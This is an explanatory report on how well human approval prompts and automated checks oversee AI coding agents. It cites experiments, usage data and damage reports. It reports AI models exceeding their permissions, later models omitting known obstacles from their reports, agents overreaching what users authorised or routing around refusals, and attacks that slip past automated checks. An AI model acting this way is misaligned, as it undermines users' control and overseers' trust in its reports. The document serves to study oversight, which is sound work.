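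Astra had improved on another safety measure, which tests whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. Nothing links that improvement to the quiet underperformance, and many other things changed between the two models. The later GPT-6.2 models performed much like Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A researcher who relies on such reports can at least give the same task to a second model, or describe it without mentioning safety, before concluding that the idea being tested has failed.

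## Trials and usage records of human approval

Training doesn't remove every failure, so most coding agents also ask a person to approve risky steps. Whether a harmful command runs then depends on whether that person notices the problem, much as the outcome in Tempe came to depend on one distracted operator. The prompt doesn't make the agent less likely to propose such a command. If a tired developer approves a command that deletes her records, she loses them as she would have without the prompt, and the log records her approval.

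### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company was replacing most of the agent's permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ran.

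The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

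A human reviewer would have added very little to the software check. The two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The testers blocked 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed, so people and software tended to miss the same commands. A reviewer who saw only a few doubtful requests might do better than one who saw them all, but the experiment didn't test that.

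Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, where people check less carefully as they are asked to approve more actions. Some of the drop may instead occur because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, though, so regular breaks would not have made these testers good reviewers. If every tester had always done as well as testers did early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870.

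### How well the result carries over

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let its agent run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The company doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent on this test.

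People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 20 volunteers conventional approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people approve or refuse everything a simulated assistant did.

| Experiment | Requests that people should have refused | Share they refused |
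|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People who see a bad request every second or third time have good reason to keep reading each one. This may explain part of the difference, although the experiments also used different people, tasks and definitions of a bad request. Dangerous commands are rare in ordinary coding, so the 13.6 per cent figure is probably closer to real use than the other two.

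### What developers do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves an even larger share, 99.1 per cent. A developer may also reject a plan because she wants a different design, not because it is dangerous.

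Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts take more attention than people want to give. An allow-rule lets commands of a certain kind run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of Claude Code's active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

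If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and if users were as alert as the testers, prompts in the remaining three-quarters of sessions would stop about 10 per cent of all dangerous commands. The allow-rules would lower that figure further.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. The share passed 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have replaced some of their approvals with watching. Interrupting an agent can stop it from continuing in the wrong direction, but cannot restore a file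 it has already deleted.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skim them and 21 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported and come from volunteers, and the testers' results suggest that careful reading may be rarer than people think.

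In the same survey, about 77 per cent of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests, so an average over all prompts may understate how well people handle those that look risky. 82 per cent were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. This is compensating behaviour, but it is sensible if the isolation holds. Hospital doctors, who dismissed at least half of their drug alerts in most studies, had no such protection.

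### What an automated check leaves behind

Claude Code's check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about only those. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that, in a sample of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It let through 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

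With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any danger that nobody noticed.

Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At these rates, the check would let one or two of the ten run, while people as alert as the testers would let eight or nine run. The check would also block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six of its blocks would be mistakes. Each mistake causes little disruption, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the job. The software goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

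The user then has to judge the hardest cases with little recent practice, the side effect of automation that Busby and Sedmak described. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) predicts the same effect for AI agents, but it draws mainly on research about other kinds of automation and about how people use chatbots. Nobody has measured this loss of skill in people who take over from an automated reviewer.

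In most of the dangerous actions that Anthropic examined after the check had let them through, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic concedes that a person who reads every command carefully may be worse off with the check, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

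Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside its project without a check, because developers can usually restore earlier versions. OpenAI's system also lets some actions skip review. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a typical 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 ran without review in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of those refusals and asked a person after three, so a developer faced three interruptions instead of 720. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial test cases of overeager behaviour.

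Fixing a check can also make it miss some attacks it would have caught before. After Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's check with invented cases, Anthropic gave the check more information about the files and systems it protects. On a fresh set of attacks, the revised check caught about half of those the old version missed, but let through about 2 per cent of those the old version caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

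### Did fewer serious failures happen in real use?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

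These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the manual and automated modes had the same number of sessions, and each had ten with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though both modes were equally safe. Developers also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The field data are consistent with the experiment, but would be weak evidence on their own.

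In another test, an outside company ran 72 prompt-injection attacks, ten times each. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the automated check on, and only 0.09 per cent succeeded with it off, so the models themselves provided almost all of the protection. The strongest evidence for the check is the paired experiment, which covers clearly dangerous commands in coding. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would turn the check on by default in most of its Claude apps, where people do many other kinds of work.

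### Rules that people write in advance

A user could avoid most approval prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in a trial whose main analyses were preregistered. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks and count as overreach.

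One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decides | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent, including writing rules |
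|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, case by case | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval, and the difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The difference between the rules and the model's filter was not significant after that correction. The rules also did not reliably save time.

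Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Those rules prompted them about 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133. Only 15 cases ran automatically under an "allow" rule. No task required private information, so "never" would have been the ideal rule for it, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

When the rules led to a prompt, people approved overreach 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the case-by-case group. Selection could explain part of that gap, since the strictest participants had blocked some actions in advance and never saw those prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because even with every automatic block counted as a refusal, 148 of the 245 cases of overreach (60 per cent) went ahead.

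Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that anything still reaching them was probably fine, which would be another case of compensating behaviour, but the trial can't confirm this. Yan also added participants to only the rules group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

Overreach isn't always harmful. In the case-by-case group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The result for private messages is more worrying. In the same group, 35 per cent let the assistant read them, compared with 74 per cent of those whose own rule had produced the prompt.

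The middle row of the table shows that cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people block more overreach. The whole session took about 11 minutes, though, so few participants would have had time to tire.

### What the damage reports can show

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents that had misused their access to files, or could have. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run without approving each action, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files (a few reports fall into both groups). Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the losses could not be fully recovered.

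Like accident investigations, these reports start from failures, so they can't show how often prompts work or whether switching them off is more dangerous. But the 31 uninformative prompts point to a problem that reviewers can't solve just by being alert. A request to run a project's set-up program looks routine, and reviewers can't know what it will change unless they read the program.

Other causes besides the reviewers were the model's own mistakes, which contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the surrounding software, which contributed to 218. If a company responded to such an accident only by telling its developers to read more carefully, most of the causes would remain.

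### Attention as a limited budget

If scrutiny declines as prompts pile up, each unnecessary prompt makes the next important one less likely to get a careful reading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of requests, her capacity, and then gets worse:

Reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

Turan simulated a human reviewer's work on 125 actions that a language model and a set of rules had scored for risk. The system sent the reviewer only the actions above a chosen score and ran the rest. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the share of dangerous actions she stops, stays between 0.2 and 1. With a capacity of 25, she stops every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th and one in five from the 65th onwards.

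| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending reviewers fewer actions makes the system safer. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to data from real people. The test set is also unusual because two-thirds of its actions needed approval or a block.

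Anthropic's testers provide a rough way to make the model more realistic. Suppose a reviewer stops 17 per cent of dangerous commands in her first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that, and an agent makes 200 requests, four of them dangerous and evenly spaced. If she sees all 200, she will stop 0.32 dangerous commands on average (one chance at 17 per cent and three at 5 per cent). If a filter sends her only 50 requests, the result depends on which ones it picks:

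- With 50 requests chosen at random, she sees one dangerous command and stops 0.17 on average, about half as many as before.
- With two of the four dangerous commands among the 50, she stops 0.34, about the same as before.
- With all four among the 50, she stops 0.68, about twice as many.

Showing the reviewer fewer prompts helps only if the filter is good at finding dangerous commands. With a good filter, more than three of the four dangerous commands would still run, because this reviewer misses most of them even when she is fresh.

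### Better prompts and better moments to ask

Reviewers might miss fewer requests they should refuse if the approval prompt gave them more information. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Earlier in the task, the agent copied raw invoice data into a report, and it now asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary prompt gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information about such requests.

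| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

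People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and half of the requests were unsafe.

The extra reading prevents few unsafe approvals when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in 100 is unsafe, the consequence summary would prevent about three more unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests than the short description. It would also add 4.7 hours of reading and, if the small fall in harmless approvals is real, 58 needless refusals. That is about an hour and a half of reading for each unsafe approval prevented, which is worthwhile for payments or customer data but not for every command. The summary also depends on software that traces where each file came from, which detected 89 per cent of violations in a separate test.

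Reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people do think about plans. No one has shown that they spot the dangers in them. A plan may leave out side effects that the agent doesn't know about, and the agent may depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. A good test would repeat Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous step hidden in a plan.

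Checking work along the way can save time as well as prevent failures. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared agents that ask for confirmation only at the end with agents that also ask at chosen points during the task. The 48 participants finished 13.5 per cent faster with the intermediate checks, and 81 per cent preferred them.

A simplified version of the trade-off shows why the best number of checks changes. Suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps, each check takes one minute, and an agent that goes wrong has to redo everything since its mistake. With k evenly spaced checks, the last of them at the end, a mistake costs 15/k minutes on average. If p is the chance of a mistake in a run:

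Expected overhead in minutes = k + p × 15/k

| Checks | Overhead if half of runs go wrong | Overhead if one run in ten goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 3 | 5.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 30 | 30.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |

Three checks are best for the unreliable agent, and a single check at the end is best for the more reliable one. Checking every step is by far the worst choice for both. However, the calculation applies only to mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work.

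### Making the action reversible

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that makes more mistakes reversible. An agent's changes stay in a holding area until the user accepts them, and the agent sees a list of what each command changed. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine-looking commands with destructive side effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. With the new file system, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the original files were safe.

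On 112 ordinary file tasks, the success rate was 99 per cent with the new system and 98 per cent without it, and prompts fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The system is the most promising of the remedies because it removes prompts without relying on anyone to predict what a command will do. But Zhong and colleagues used a program to answer the prompts, so they didn't test whether a person would reject the bad changes in the final list. People might give a long list at the end of the day no more attention than they give the fortieth prompt.

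Users also need to know what a refusal rules out. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. The researchers suggest that software should let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

A holding area can't undo a password leak, so Zhong and colleagues' system still asks before an agent opens files in places the user hasn't approved. These prompts are few and guard against permanent harm, so they deserve half a minute's careful reading more than requests to run routine commands do.
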